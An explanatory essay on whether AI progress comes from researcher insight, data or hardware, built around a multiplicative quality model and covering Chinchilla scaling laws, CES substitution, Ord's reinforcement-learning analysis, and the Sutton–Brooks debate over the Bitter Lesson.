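# Insight or compute: what drives AI progress, and the model of AI quality as insight times data times hardware

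## What does it mean to say that AI quality is insight times data times hardware?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems have improved rapidly over the past fifteen years, and people who study the field usually explain the improvement by a short list of inputs: the knowledge of researchers, the material that systems learn from, and the machines that do the calculating. A simple model turns that list into a formula. It takes the quality of an AI system, Q, to be researcher insight, I, multiplied by training data, D, multiplied by hardware, H:

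Q = I × D × H

Insight means what researchers know about how to build and train AI systems, including what to train them on. Data means everything a system learns from, whether people wrote it or another AI system generated it. Hardware means the chips and the machines that contain them. The formula is a simplification, and nobody can measure a lab's insight and calculate the product. But anyone who accepts the formula must also accept some definite claims about trade-offs, which are easier to judge with a rough picture of how a modern system is made. The best-studied case is the language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

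### How training works

A language model predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. These pieces, called tokens, are words or parts of words. The model is a neural network, which consists of layers of simple calculating units and the connections between them. The numbers that set the strength of each connection are the model's parameters, or weights. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had about 175 billion parameters.

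The parameters start at arbitrary values, so the first predictions are worthless. Training then runs through an enormous body of text. Douglas and Verstyuk (2025) explain in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants* that training changes the parameters slightly at each word to make the correct word more probable. The remaining error is the loss, and a low loss means the model gave high probability to the words that actually came next. Researchers measure the loss on text they held back from training, since a model can do well on familiar text by memorising it.

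The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) relates the loss to the number of parameters, the size of the dataset and compute, the amount of calculation done in training. Scaling laws, formulas that researchers fit to past training runs, predict the loss from such quantities. In *The Means of Prediction and the Production Function of AI*, Kasy (2026) estimates the compute for a training run as roughly the number of parameters times the number of training steps, so a bigger model needs more compute at every step.

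Developers train a model in two stages. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), pre-training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and uses billions or trillions of examples. The resulting base model has absorbed a broad range of information but is hard to use, and it will continue whatever text it is given, whether a recipe or hate speech. In post-training, developers adapt it to particular tasks and shape its behaviour. They may train it further on good examples, reward the kinds of answers that people rate highly, or reward correct answers to mathematics and coding problems that a computer can check. Bengio and colleagues also found that recent gains had come increasingly from post-training and from extra compute at the time of use, when a model works through intermediate steps before it answers.

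Kasy uses statistics to explain why more data and more compute help. Prediction error has two parts. The first arises because every training set contains chance patterns, and a model that learns them will make errors on new text. More data dilutes these patterns. The second arises because a model is too simple to capture real patterns. More compute allows a larger, more complex model that can capture them, but such a model also picks up chance patterns more easily, so extra compute helps only when data is plentiful.

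Insight affects both parts. A better network design or training method lowers the error with the same text and machines, and sometimes makes a new task possible. The standard example is the transformer, the network design used in almost all current language models. It includes a mechanism called attention, which picks out the parts of a text that matter most for the word being processed.

The line between insight and data is blurry. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, a 2020 CSET paper by Ben Buchanan, describes how OpenAI's engineers gathered almost a trillion words for GPT-3 and filtered them down to around 540 gigabytes of text. The text is data, and knowing which text to discard is insight, but measurements of the finished model show only their combined effect.

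### Hardware, compute and money

People in the field often use "hardware" and "compute" interchangeably. Bengio and colleagues note that "compute" can refer to the chips themselves or to the number of calculations a processor can perform. It is clearer to use "hardware" for the machines and "compute" for the calculations they perform. The usual unit of compute is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of numbers with a decimal point.

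Suppose a lab owns 10,000 chips, each capable of 10^15 FLOP per second, and runs them for 90 days (about 7.8 million seconds) at 40 percent of their top speed. Multiplying these four figures gives roughly 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Running the same chips for 180 days would double the compute without the lab buying any more chips. For comparison, Bengio and colleagues judge that the largest training runs had probably passed 10^26 FLOP by 2025.

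A lab could also get more compute by using its chips more fully, but there seems to be little room for this. The forum comment *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims* compares the share of their chips' top speed that large training runs achieved, and finds less than a twofold difference over six years. Engineers improved their software during that time, but clusters also grew, and chips in larger clusters lose more time passing data to one another. Nearly all the difference in compute between big runs therefore comes from the number of chips, their speed and the running time.

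Spending on hardware is also distinct from the amount of hardware, H. Douglas and Verstyuk estimated the stock of computing power in the United States by multiplying each year's investment by the computing speed that a dollar bought that year, then subtracting for machines that wore out or became obsolete. The stock grew enormously, almost entirely because the price of computation fell, while spending rose much less. A lab's H would therefore rise over time even if its budget stayed flat.

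A lab's budget pays for salaries and data as well as H, so a rich lab can raise all three factors at once. Labs also use some of their chips for research rather than for training the models they release, so part of H goes into producing I. According to Bengio and colleagues, AI companies spend most of their compute budget on research and development, on top of final training runs that cost around $500 million each in early 2026.

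### The three-input account

The three factors come from a division that computer scientists have long used. Buchanan named it the "AI triad" in his paper for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) and summarized it in one sentence: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." Bengio and colleagues use the same division when they attribute progress to compute, algorithmic advances and data.

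Other writers add to the list. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) adds the people whose expertise brings the three together. Kasy adds energy. Allan Dafoe's *AI Governance*, a 2018 research agenda for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, lists five inputs: computing power, talent, data, insight and money. It makes sense to list talent and insight separately, because talent belongs to whoever employs it, while an insight is available to everyone once it is published.

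All of these are lists of inputs, which leave open how much of each is needed and whether more of one can substitute for another. Buchanan himself did not weigh the three equally. In a later interview, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he called computing power "the fulcrum" and recalled urging policymakers in 2020 to focus on it instead of data. The product model goes further than the triad because it specifies that the inputs multiply.

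### What the product implies

If any factor is zero, quality is zero, so chips produce nothing without data to train on. Doubling any one factor doubles quality, and doubling all three multiplies it by eight. Each factor also adds more when the others are larger. One more unit of hardware adds insight × data to quality, so a lab with better methods and more data gains more from an extra chip than its rivals do.

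As long as no factor is zero, a lab can make up for a shortage of one factor with more of another. Suppose two labs have the same data (D = 1). Lab A has ordinary methods and a lot of hardware (I = 1, H = 10). Lab B has five times the insight and a fifth of the hardware (I = 5, H = 2). The product is 10 for both labs, so the model gives them the same AI quality.

Lab A: 1 × 1 × 10 = 10

Lab B: 5 × 1 × 2 = 10

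The two systems are equally good. Any other lab with D = 1 would match them if its insight and hardware multiplied to 10, such as 2 and 5, or 20 and 0.5. A Lab C with ordinary methods and Lab B's modest hardware could also match them if it collected five times the data.

Some real cases roughly fit the model. Bengio and colleagues point out that OpenAI's GPT-5 outperforms its earlier GPT-4.5 on a range of tests, although OpenAI probably used less compute to train it. Under the model, insight or data must have risen by more than compute fell. Other cases fit badly. Kasy argues that medical breakthroughs from the human genome have been slow to arrive because reliable prediction would take far more genomes than there are living people. If AI quality were strictly a product, a lab could make up for that shortage with enough chips.

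In a footnote, Dafoe's agenda illustrates how progress might depend on its inputs with a much stricter formula, in which quality equals the smallest of the three factors. Labs A and B both score 1, since each has D = 1, and nine tenths of Lab A's hardware goes unused until the lab has better methods and more data. Dafoe calls such a reserve an overhang.

The closest relative of the product that anyone has fitted to data is the one Douglas and Verstyuk use. Their outputs are papers, patents and scores on AI tests across the whole field, and their inputs are computing capital, K, and the number of researchers, L. They multiply the inputs together after raising each to a power:

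Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Here A is a catch-all for productivity. The powers are elasticities, which Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) define in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* as the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent. In the plain product every elasticity is 1. In the weighted version, doubling the computing capital raises output by only about 15 percent, while doubling the number of researchers raises it by about 74 percent. Douglas and Verstyuk took the powers from the share of output that American research organisations spend on payroll, about 80 percent, rather than choosing them to fit the curve. That is a reasonable first guess, but it assumes that AI research divides its spending between people and machines much as other research does, which may not be true of an industry that builds data centres on the present scale.

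### How logarithms divide up the growth

Suppose a lab starts with every factor at 1 and reaches Lab B's levels of I = 5 and H = 2. Its quality has risen from 1 to 10. How much of the rise came from insight?

Plain subtraction gives no stable answer because the result depends on which improvement is counted first. If insight improves first, quality goes from 1 to 5, a gain of 4, and the hardware then adds 5. If the hardware improves first, it adds 1 and insight then adds 8, twice its contribution in the first case.

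Logarithms remove the problem, because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms:

log Q = log I + log D + log H

In base 10, the logarithm of 5 is about 0.70 and that of 2 is about 0.30. They add up to 1, which is the logarithm of 10. Insight therefore accounts for 70 percent of the growth and hardware for 30 percent, in whichever order they arrived. The same sum works for every mixture that reaches a quality of 10 from the same start:

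| Lab | I | D | H | Share from insight | Share from data | Share from hardware |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| B | 5 | 1 | 2 | 70% | 0% | 30% |
| C | 1 | 5 | 2 | 0% | 70% | 30% |

Because the factors multiply, their growth rates add when measured in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten. Aschenbrenner (2024), in the much-debated essay *Situational Awareness*, calls this method "counting the OOMs". He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency each grow by about half an order of magnitude a year, which is a factor of roughly 3.2. Together, they give about tenfold growth a year.

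If the factors are raised to different powers, each factor's growth counts in proportion to its power. Douglas and Verstyuk use this to explain the old puzzle of why AI papers and patents have doubled only about every ten years while computing resources have doubled about every two. With a power of 0.2, five doublings of computing capital yield one doubling of output, which is the ratio they observed.

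Insight has no unit, so researchers have to infer it from its effects, usually by measuring how much less compute a given result takes than it used to. Cunningham and colleagues define algorithmic efficiency this way. As one simple measure, they report that the training time needed to match the loss of GPT-2, a 2019 model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an essay by Anson Ho, multiplies such an efficiency gain by the training compute to get "effective compute". This product has two factors rather than three because the efficiency gain includes both better methods and better data.

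This bookkeeping divides growth among the factors but doesn't show what caused each factor to grow. *The Transformative Effects of AI on International Economics* (2023) reports a similar criticism, that functions of this family account poorly for inputs that depend on one another. If Lab B made its discoveries by running thousands of experiments on rented chips, the table attributes 70 percent of the gain to insight, even though the lab could not have made that gain without the hardware.

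### Two questions the model raises

One question is which factor has driven progress. In *Conversation with an AI Researcher*, the blogger jefftk (2017) reports that an AI researcher at a large industry lab credited it almost entirely to hardware and data. Our World in Data's *Scaling up AI* (2025) likewise attributes much of the recent improvement to building larger versions of existing kinds of system. But the 700-fold fall in training time suggests that better methods, better data, or both have also mattered a great deal.

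The other question is whether two equally capable systems are equally controllable when one owes its quality to insight and the other to hardware. The formula can't answer this, because it gives Lab A and Lab B the same score and has no term for how well people can predict, direct, correct and stop each lab's system. Lab B, with five times the insight, may also understand its system better. But insight in this model means knowing how to get good results, and researchers can know that a training method works without knowing why.

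## Does quality really behave like a product?

The plain product implies that a lab short of data can always make up for it with enough hardware. Researchers have come close to testing this directly by training hundreds of language models of different sizes on different amounts of text and recording the loss each one reached.

### The Chinchilla law

The best-known results appear in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022) by Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, who trained more than 400 models at DeepMind. The models had between 70 million and 16 billion parameters, and they learned from 5 billion to 500 billion tokens of text. This formula describes the losses:

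L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

People call it the Chinchilla law, after a model the team built to test its findings. L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other letters are constants that the team fitted to the results.

E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because many different words can follow a phrase like "she opened the". A/N^α is the extra loss from having a limited number of parameters, and B/D^β is the extra loss from training on a limited amount of text. The exponents α and β set how quickly these two terms shrink as N and D grow.

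The published constants are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Chinchilla has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Its limited size adds 0.08 to E and its limited data adds 0.16, so the total loss is about 1.94.

If the lab builds a model with ten times the parameters and trains it on the same text, the size term falls to 0.04 and the loss to about 1.89. Even with infinitely many parameters, the loss would only fall to about 1.85, because the data term doesn't depend on model size.

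| Model and data | Training compute | Loss, published constants | Loss, later re-analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla | 1× | 1.94 | 1.97 |
| Ten times the parameters | 10× | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| Ten times the data | 10× | 1.86 | 1.93 |
| Ten times both | 100× | 1.81 | 1.89 |
| Unlimited parameters, same data | unlimited | 1.85 | 1.89 |

This floor is a serious problem for the plain product, in which enough hardware can reach any quality. With the published constants, a lab with 1.4 trillion tokens can never reach a loss of 1.81, but a lab with ten times as much text can. Measuring quality on another scale wouldn't help, because the first lab still couldn't match the second.

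The last column uses constants from *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024), which recovered 240 of the data points from a figure in the original paper and refitted the formula. The original paper's constants fit badly because rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 made the data term about 13 percent too large for a typical dataset, and because the program that searched for the best constants had stopped too early.

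The correction changes the losses only slightly, but it changes the advice on how to spend a compute budget. The published constants imply about 70 training tokens per parameter, while the corrected ones imply about 20, the ratio the DeepMind team used for Chinchilla and had also found by two other methods. The parameter counts in the original paper are ambiguous by up to 15 percent, but Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the ratio stays at about 20 whichever count one uses.

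It is less certain that the two terms should simply be added. Adding them implies that a larger model lowers the loss by the same amount whether text is scarce or plentiful. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi and colleagues, 2026) tested this on several hundred training runs and found that it isn't quite true. A larger model helps more when there is more data, and vice versa. The plain product has this property, but the Chinchilla law does not.

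Their own formula raises the sum of the two terms to a power before adding E. On one set of runs, this cut the average error in predicting the largest models from 5.2 percent to 0.7 percent, but it barely helped on another set. Ajroldi, Onuțu and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models*, also found that such formulas work well for models trained on unusually little or unusually much text for their size. Under the new formula, the loss still has a floor if the data stays fixed, however large the model becomes.

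Other work gives more reasons to be careful with the exact numbers. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the Chinchilla law describes the original runs well as a whole, but predicts large runs poorly when fitted only to small ones. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026), general-purpose statistical methods fitted the same runs better than the law did. The law also assumes the model reads each piece of text once. A lab that runs out of text can repeat it, but *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) describes an extension of the law in which each repetition adds less than the one before.

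### Training compute already contains data

Compute has its own simple rule:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

C is the training compute in FLOP. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues explain where the 6 comes from in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). To predict one token, the model does roughly one multiplication and one addition for each parameter, or 2 operations. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about twice as many, or 4 more. Hoffmann and colleagues counted the operations in more detail for six models and found that the rule was never off by more than about 10 percent. For Chinchilla, the rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP.

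Training compute C already includes D, so multiplying data by compute counts the data twice. Suppose a lab doubles its text and keeps the model the same size. Training then takes twice the compute, so D and H both double, and the plain product gives four times the quality for a single change.

Measuring H by the number of chips doesn't solve the problem. If a lab doubles its text but has the same chips and the same training time, it has to halve the size of its model. Under the plain product, quality would double. But with the corrected constants, a Chinchilla with half the parameters and twice the text would have a slightly worse loss, 1.98 instead of 1.97.

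How a lab divides its compute between model size and data therefore matters a great deal. Gopher, an earlier DeepMind model, took about as much compute to train as Chinchilla, but it had four times the parameters and was trained on only 300 billion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.6 percent on MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, and Gopher scored 60.0 percent. Chinchilla's training method also differed in a few other ways, so the better balance between size and data may not explain the whole difference.

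Gopher's proportions followed the best advice of the time. Kaplan and colleagues had concluded that a lab with ten times the compute should make its model about 5.5 times larger and use only 1.8 times the data. Hoffmann's team found that both should grow by a factor of about 3.2. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues calculate in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that following the newer advice cuts the compute needed for a given loss by a factor of two to four at the scale of the largest models of the time. This is an example of insight replacing hardware, since the lab only has to divide its compute differently between model size and data.

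### Where a product does fit

If a lab always keeps model size and data in balance, the loss depends only on compute. With the corrected constants, ten times the compute removes about a third of the loss above E, so Chinchilla's loss would fall from 1.97 to about 1.92.

Insight can then enter as a multiplier. Suppose a new training method reaches any given loss with a third of the compute. A lab that uses it with 10^25 FLOP gets the same loss as a lab that uses the old method with 3 × 10^25 FLOP. Researchers can therefore multiply training compute by the efficiency gain to get effective compute.

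Ho and colleagues add software progress to the Chinchilla law. They multiply the number of parameters, N, by one efficiency factor and the number of training tokens, D, by another, and let both factors grow each year. A model with better software then performs like a larger model trained on more text.

The multiplication works only if the efficiency gain is the same at every scale. Epoch AI's essay explains this with a graph of capability against the logarithm of training compute. An innovation that saves the same share of compute at every scale moves the line to the left without changing its slope. If the line also becomes steeper, the gain depends on how much compute the lab uses, and no single number can describe it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) suggests that the gains from some important innovations do depend on scale.

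We can't tell from past results how common this is. Ho's team compared about 90 versions of their formula on data from about 230 language models. Their preferred version kept the slopes fixed, but versions with changing slopes predicted new results almost as well.

Part of the original model still holds if we use effective compute. If insight means efficiency, and Labs A and B can both get enough text, their effective compute is equal and so is their loss. But each doubling of effective compute lowers the loss by a small amount, which gets smaller each time, rather than doubling quality.

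### Cobb–Douglas and CES

Economists have long used formulas for inputs that can partly replace one another. The weighted product that Douglas and Verstyuk applied to AI research is a Cobb–Douglas function, in which each input has its own exponent.

The exponents don't remove the main weakness of the plain product. In a Cobb–Douglas function, a lab can still make up for any shortage, as long as it has at least a little of every input. A more flexible formula is the CES function, short for "constant elasticity of substitution". For insight and hardware with equal weights, it is:

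Q = (½ × I^ρ + ½ × H^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input replaces the other. If chips become 1 percent cheaper relative to researchers, a lab that minimizes its costs will use about σ percent more chips per researcher.

*Cheaper AI, More Informality?* (2026), an economic model of AI and work in developing countries, uses the standard terms. Inputs with an elasticity above 1 are substitutes, and inputs with an elasticity below 1 are complements. At exactly 1, the CES function becomes a Cobb–Douglas function. The elasticity decides which of the two labs is better:

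| Elasticity of substitution | Lab A (I = 1, H = 10) | Lab B (I = 5, H = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 (the smaller input decides) | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.9 |
| 1 (Cobb–Douglas) | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 2 | 4.3 | 3.3 |
| Unlimited (simple average) | 5.5 | 3.5 |

The labs tie only when the elasticity is 1. If it is higher, Lab A wins because its large stock of hardware more than makes up for its ordinary methods. If it is lower, Lab B wins because its mixture is more even. An elasticity below 1 also limits the quality a lab can reach by adding hardware alone. At 0.5, a lab with I = 1 can never get above a quality of 2, even with infinite hardware, so Lab A could never catch up with Lab B by buying chips. An elasticity close to 0 gives Dafoe's strict formula, in which quality equals the smallest factor.

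Model size and data are complements, in the sense that their elasticity of substitution is below 1. When α and β are equal, size and data substitute for each other in the Chinchilla law exactly as they would in a CES function, with an elasticity of 1/(1 + α). The corrected exponents are nearly equal, at about 0.35 and 0.37, which gives an elasticity of about 0.74. This figure doesn't depend on how one measures quality, because it only describes which combinations of size and data are equally good.

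It can't be carried over to insight and hardware, though. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) assumes an elasticity of substitution of 1 between scientists and compute in research, and notes that the best investments would differ if scientists were harder to replace.

### Quality has no natural unit

It is hard to say whether doubling an input doubles quality, because nobody agrees on what twice the quality would be. Douglas and Verstyuk found that the number of AI papers doubled about every ten years, while their index of AI test results doubled every two and a half to three years, so the two measures give very different rates of progress for the same field.

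Loss is the most precise measure, and it has a useful interpretation. It is the average of the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each correct token. Reversing the logarithm turns Chinchilla's loss of 1.94 into a typical probability of about 14 percent (strictly, a geometric average). In this unit, the Chinchilla law really is a product:

0.185 × 0.92 × 0.85 ≈ 0.144

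The first number is the best that any predictor could do. The second is the share left after the loss from limited parameters, and the third is the share left after the loss from limited data. A bigger model can bring 0.92 closer to 1, and more data can do the same for 0.85, but neither can go above 1. So quality can behave like a product even though each factor has a ceiling.

Loss is a poor measure of what a model can do. With the published constants, the Chinchilla law predicts a loss of about 1.99 for Gopher, less than 3 percent above Chinchilla's, but the two models' MMLU scores differed by 7.6 percentage points. Losses are also hard to compare between models that divide text into tokens differently.

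Benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions, are closer to what people care about. But a score can't go above 100 percent, so a model that scores 60 percent can't double its score. Scores also tend to follow an S-shaped curve, staying near the bottom while a test is too hard, then rising quickly, then leveling off near the top.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, tried to avoid this problem by combining 38 benchmarks into one scale. They used 1,324 scores from 179 models to estimate each model's capability and each test's difficulty. A model whose capability equals a test's difficulty should score about 50 percent on it. They estimated GPT-4's capability at 1.60 and GPT-5's at 2.65.

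The zero point of this scale is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful, and it makes no sense to say that GPT-5 is 1.7 times as good as GPT-4. The team used three families of Llama models, each trained with one recipe at several sizes, to estimate how much capability rises with compute. On average, ten times the compute adds about 0.39 to the score, a little over a third of the difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

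They also related their scale to time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the tasks take people. Each step up the scale multiplies the time horizon. Together, the two estimates imply that the time horizon grows roughly as training compute to the power of 0.62, so doubling the compute makes it about 54 percent longer. This figure is rough, because the three Llama families give powers from about 0.44 to 0.74. The effect of compute also depends on the unit used to measure quality, since doubling compute lowers the loss slightly, adds a fixed amount to the capability scale and multiplies the time horizon.

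Any single number also hides differences in what models do well. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that Claude models did better than their overall capability would suggest on a coding benchmark and worse on one involving images. The reverse was true of some Gemini models.

### Compute spent on answers

So far, H has stood for the hardware that trains a model. A model also needs hardware every time someone uses it, and this affects how developers train it. The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter gives the lowest loss for a given training budget, but a smaller model is cheaper to run. *Agentic Large Language Models* explains that developers therefore train small models on far more text than this. Meta's Llama 3 8B was trained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter.

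Reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, also usually give better answers when they can write more. GPT-5's score of 2.65 is for its high reasoning setting. Quality therefore depends partly on how much compute the user pays for.

In October 2025, Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford University, compared the two kinds of compute behind these models. One is used for reinforcement learning, the post-training stage that rewards a model for correct answers, and the other is used by the model to answer. His main evidence was two charts that OpenAI published with o1, its first reasoning model. They show scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high school students.

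A hundred times more compute for answering raised the score from about 20 to 80 percent, while a hundred times more reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 percent. At that rate, going from 20 to 80 percent would take 10,000 times more reinforcement learning. The chart for o3, the next model, fits this pattern, rising from about 26 to 88 percent over a 10,000-fold increase.

Ord then compared both with pre-training. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times more pre-training compute. Earlier estimates suggested that the same gain would take about 1,000 times more compute for producing answers. Ord estimated that it would take about a million times more compute for reinforcement learning.

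At first, labs could scale up reinforcement learning at little extra cost because they had used so little of it. In Ord's example, a tenfold increase raises the total cost of training from 1.01 to 1.1 times the cost of pre-training. But by July 2025, xAI had reported using about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training in its model Grok 4. From that point, another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning would make training 5.5 times as expensive overall. Ord concluded that labs had nearly exhausted the gains they could get cheaply from reinforcement learning, and that more of the later progress would have to come from compute used to produce answers.

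The evidence for the exact rates is thin. OpenAI had removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, so Ord inferred the scale from the spacing. Most of the results come from one mathematics competition, and percentages on a single test are a poor unit of quality. The rates also describe the methods of 2024 and 2025, and better methods could make reinforcement learning more efficient, as they have for pre-training. AI systems have continued to improve quickly since Ord wrote, though this alone doesn't show whether his rates were wrong or the gains came from elsewhere.

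Ord's analysis also suggests that training compute and inference compute work together. Reinforcement learning teaches a model to use a long series of steps well, which Ord considers the source of most of its benefit. In his first example, the model wrote about 30 times as much before answering. Unlike training, which a lab pays for once, those extra steps cost money every time someone asks a question.

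## Does the history of AI show that computation beats human insight?

Researchers argued about insight and computation long before the recent systems that scaling laws describe. The best-known contribution is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), a short essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. Sutton looked back over 70 years of AI research and concluded that general methods that make use of computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin".

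### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton's explanation starts with Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, and with the falling price of computation that came with it. Available computing power hardly changes during a single research project, so the obvious way to improve a system is to build in what people know about the task. Over a slightly longer period, far more computation becomes available, and methods that can use it outperform those that rely on built-in knowledge. A researcher could pursue both approaches, but work on one takes time from the other. Hand-written knowledge also tends to complicate a system in ways that make general methods harder to apply.

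He gives four cases. In chess, most researchers had tried to capture human understanding of the game, but the program that beat world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on special hardware and a massive search through possible moves. The same thing happened in Go about 20 years later. Researchers first used human knowledge to avoid searching, but programs later succeeded by combining search with self-play, in which a program learns to judge positions by playing against itself.

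In a 1970s speech recognition competition sponsored by DARPA, the American military research agency, some programs used knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but they lost to statistical programs that did much more calculation. Deep learning, which trains neural networks with many layers, later relied even less on human knowledge. Early vision programs looked for edges and simple shapes, or for features that people had designed. Neural networks that learn their own features have replaced these programs.

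Sutton draws a four-step pattern from these cases. Researchers build their knowledge into a system. This always helps in the short term, and they find it satisfying. Later the improvement levels off, and the built-in knowledge may even hinder further progress. Finally, a breakthrough comes from the opposite approach, scaling up computation through search and learning.

With little compute, a hand-built system outperforms a general method, but its performance levels off as compute increases, while the general method keeps improving and overtakes it. The lesson therefore holds only as long as compute keeps growing.

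Insight still matters under this lesson, because someone had to invent the search and learning methods. Sutton invented several of the learning methods himself. By his account, the hand-built systems lost only when researchers had both far more computing power and a good way to use it, and he wants the field to concentrate on general methods that make good use of added computing power. In the product model, knowledge of chess openings and knowledge of how to train a neural network both count as I, but Sutton claims that only knowledge of how to train the network keeps its value as H grows.

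His evidence is also limited to four fields where the general method won. He doesn't estimate how much of the improvement in any of them came from better methods and how much from faster machines.

### Brooks's reply

A week later, the roboticist Rodney Brooks published a rebuttal, *A Better Lesson*. He argued that the successful systems still depended on a great deal of human ingenuity, which had only moved to designing the network, choosing the training procedure, and collecting and labeling the examples.

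Brooks's main example is the convolutional network, then the standard design for recognising images. It applies the same small detectors to every part of a picture, so it doesn't have to learn separately what a cat looks like on the left and on the right. People built this feature in, and Brooks thought making a network learn it would take many orders of magnitude more computation. He also thought these networks had too little built-in knowledge. One of them mistook a stop sign with tape on it for a 45 mph speed limit sign, an error no person would make, because people know that stop signs are red.

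Later work supports both men on this example. The vision transformer, a newer design with much less built-in knowledge of images, has produced some of the best results in image recognition, as Sutton would expect. But it needs a lot of compute. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) mentions a test in which the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy gave a miniature vision transformer only as much compute as a convolutional network from 1989 had used, and it performed badly.

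Brooks's other objections were about money and energy. He pointed out that only very large companies could afford the biggest training runs, that Moore's law was slowing, and that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts while a human brain uses 20. He was right that training would be too expensive for universities. He also called using ever more computation an unsustainable way to make further progress, but companies have so far sustained it by buying far more chips.

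Language models have revived the disagreement. A February 2026 essay at Econlib, an economics website, counts GPT-3 as evidence for Sutton because its successors improved more reliably with scale than with clever design. The essay adds that people still have to work out how to structure and steer such systems. A reader replied that looking for better general learning methods does not refute the Bitter Lesson. The reader is correct, because Sutton was arguing against building in knowledge of particular tasks.

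Sutton, who wrote the Bitter Lesson, is less impressed by language models, which learn mainly from text that people wrote. In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, he describes them as roughly a quarter of intelligence and argues for systems that keep learning from their own experience. So he doesn't think adding compute to the current method is enough.

### Was hardware the only thing missing?

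Two years before Sutton's essay, the blogger Jeff Kaufman (jefftk) published a stronger view, from the anonymous researcher who credited progress almost entirely to hardware and data. The researcher also told him that if researchers in the mid-1950s had had the hardware and data of 2017, they would have reached roughly the AI of 2017 within ten to twenty years.

One of the researcher's examples was backpropagation, the procedure that works out how to adjust each parameter in a neural network with several layers. People knew how to do this decades before computers were fast enough to make it useful. The other example was AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go within a couple of years, when people had expected it to take ten. According to the researcher, a company saw promising results and put far more engineers and hardware on the problem than any university could. The company couldn't have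 made that effort much earlier because the hardware didn't exist.

This is one person's opinion, which nobody can test by rerunning history, and the examples don't fully support it. AlphaGo needed more engineers as well as more chips. Ten to twenty years of research would also involve a lot of insight, even though it actually took sixty.

Kaufman noted that the view depends on how many of the best research directions people are already pursuing. If they pursue nearly all of them, a neglected area will catch up quickly once the hardware improves. If they pursue only a few, good ideas may stay undiscovered for a long time, regardless of the hardware.

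Karpathy's experiment is a small test of whether ideas mattered. He took the 1989 network, which read handwritten digits, and added modern techniques such as a better training algorithm. Its error rate fell by more than half with the same data and no extra compute. Ideas from the intervening 33 years therefore substantially improved the old network, although researchers may have needed faster computers to find those ideas.

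### Algorithms and hardware before deep learning

Other researchers have tried to measure the two contributions. One of the earliest attempts was *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains*, a 2013 report by Katja Grace for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit. It collected records of progress in Boolean satisfiability (a type of logic puzzle), game playing, factoring large numbers, physics simulation, operations research (planning and scheduling problems) and machine learning.

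She used different methods to separate the effects of software and hardware. The organisers of the satisfiability contests ran all the programs on the same machines, so any improvement on repeated problems came from software. The programs improved by 5 to 15 percent a year. For chess, she had to estimate how much a program's rating rises when its hardware doubles in speed, and attribute the rest of the progress to software. Chess programs had gained about 50 rating points a year for four decades, and hardware seemed to account for roughly half.

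Overall, she found that algorithms contributed 50 to 100 percent as much as hardware, or between a third and a half of the total gains. Machine learning fitted this pattern least well. Its accuracy had risen more and more slowly in percentage terms, and she couldn't cleanly separate the two contributions using the available records.

Grace warned that her figures were probably too high to be typical, because people report on problems that are improving quickly. One of her stronger results was for mixed integer programming, a type of planning problem in which some quantities must be whole numbers. Software for these problems had doubled in speed about every year. Hernandez and Brown (2020) later pointed out in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* that the benchmark's designer was chief executive of a company that sold such software.

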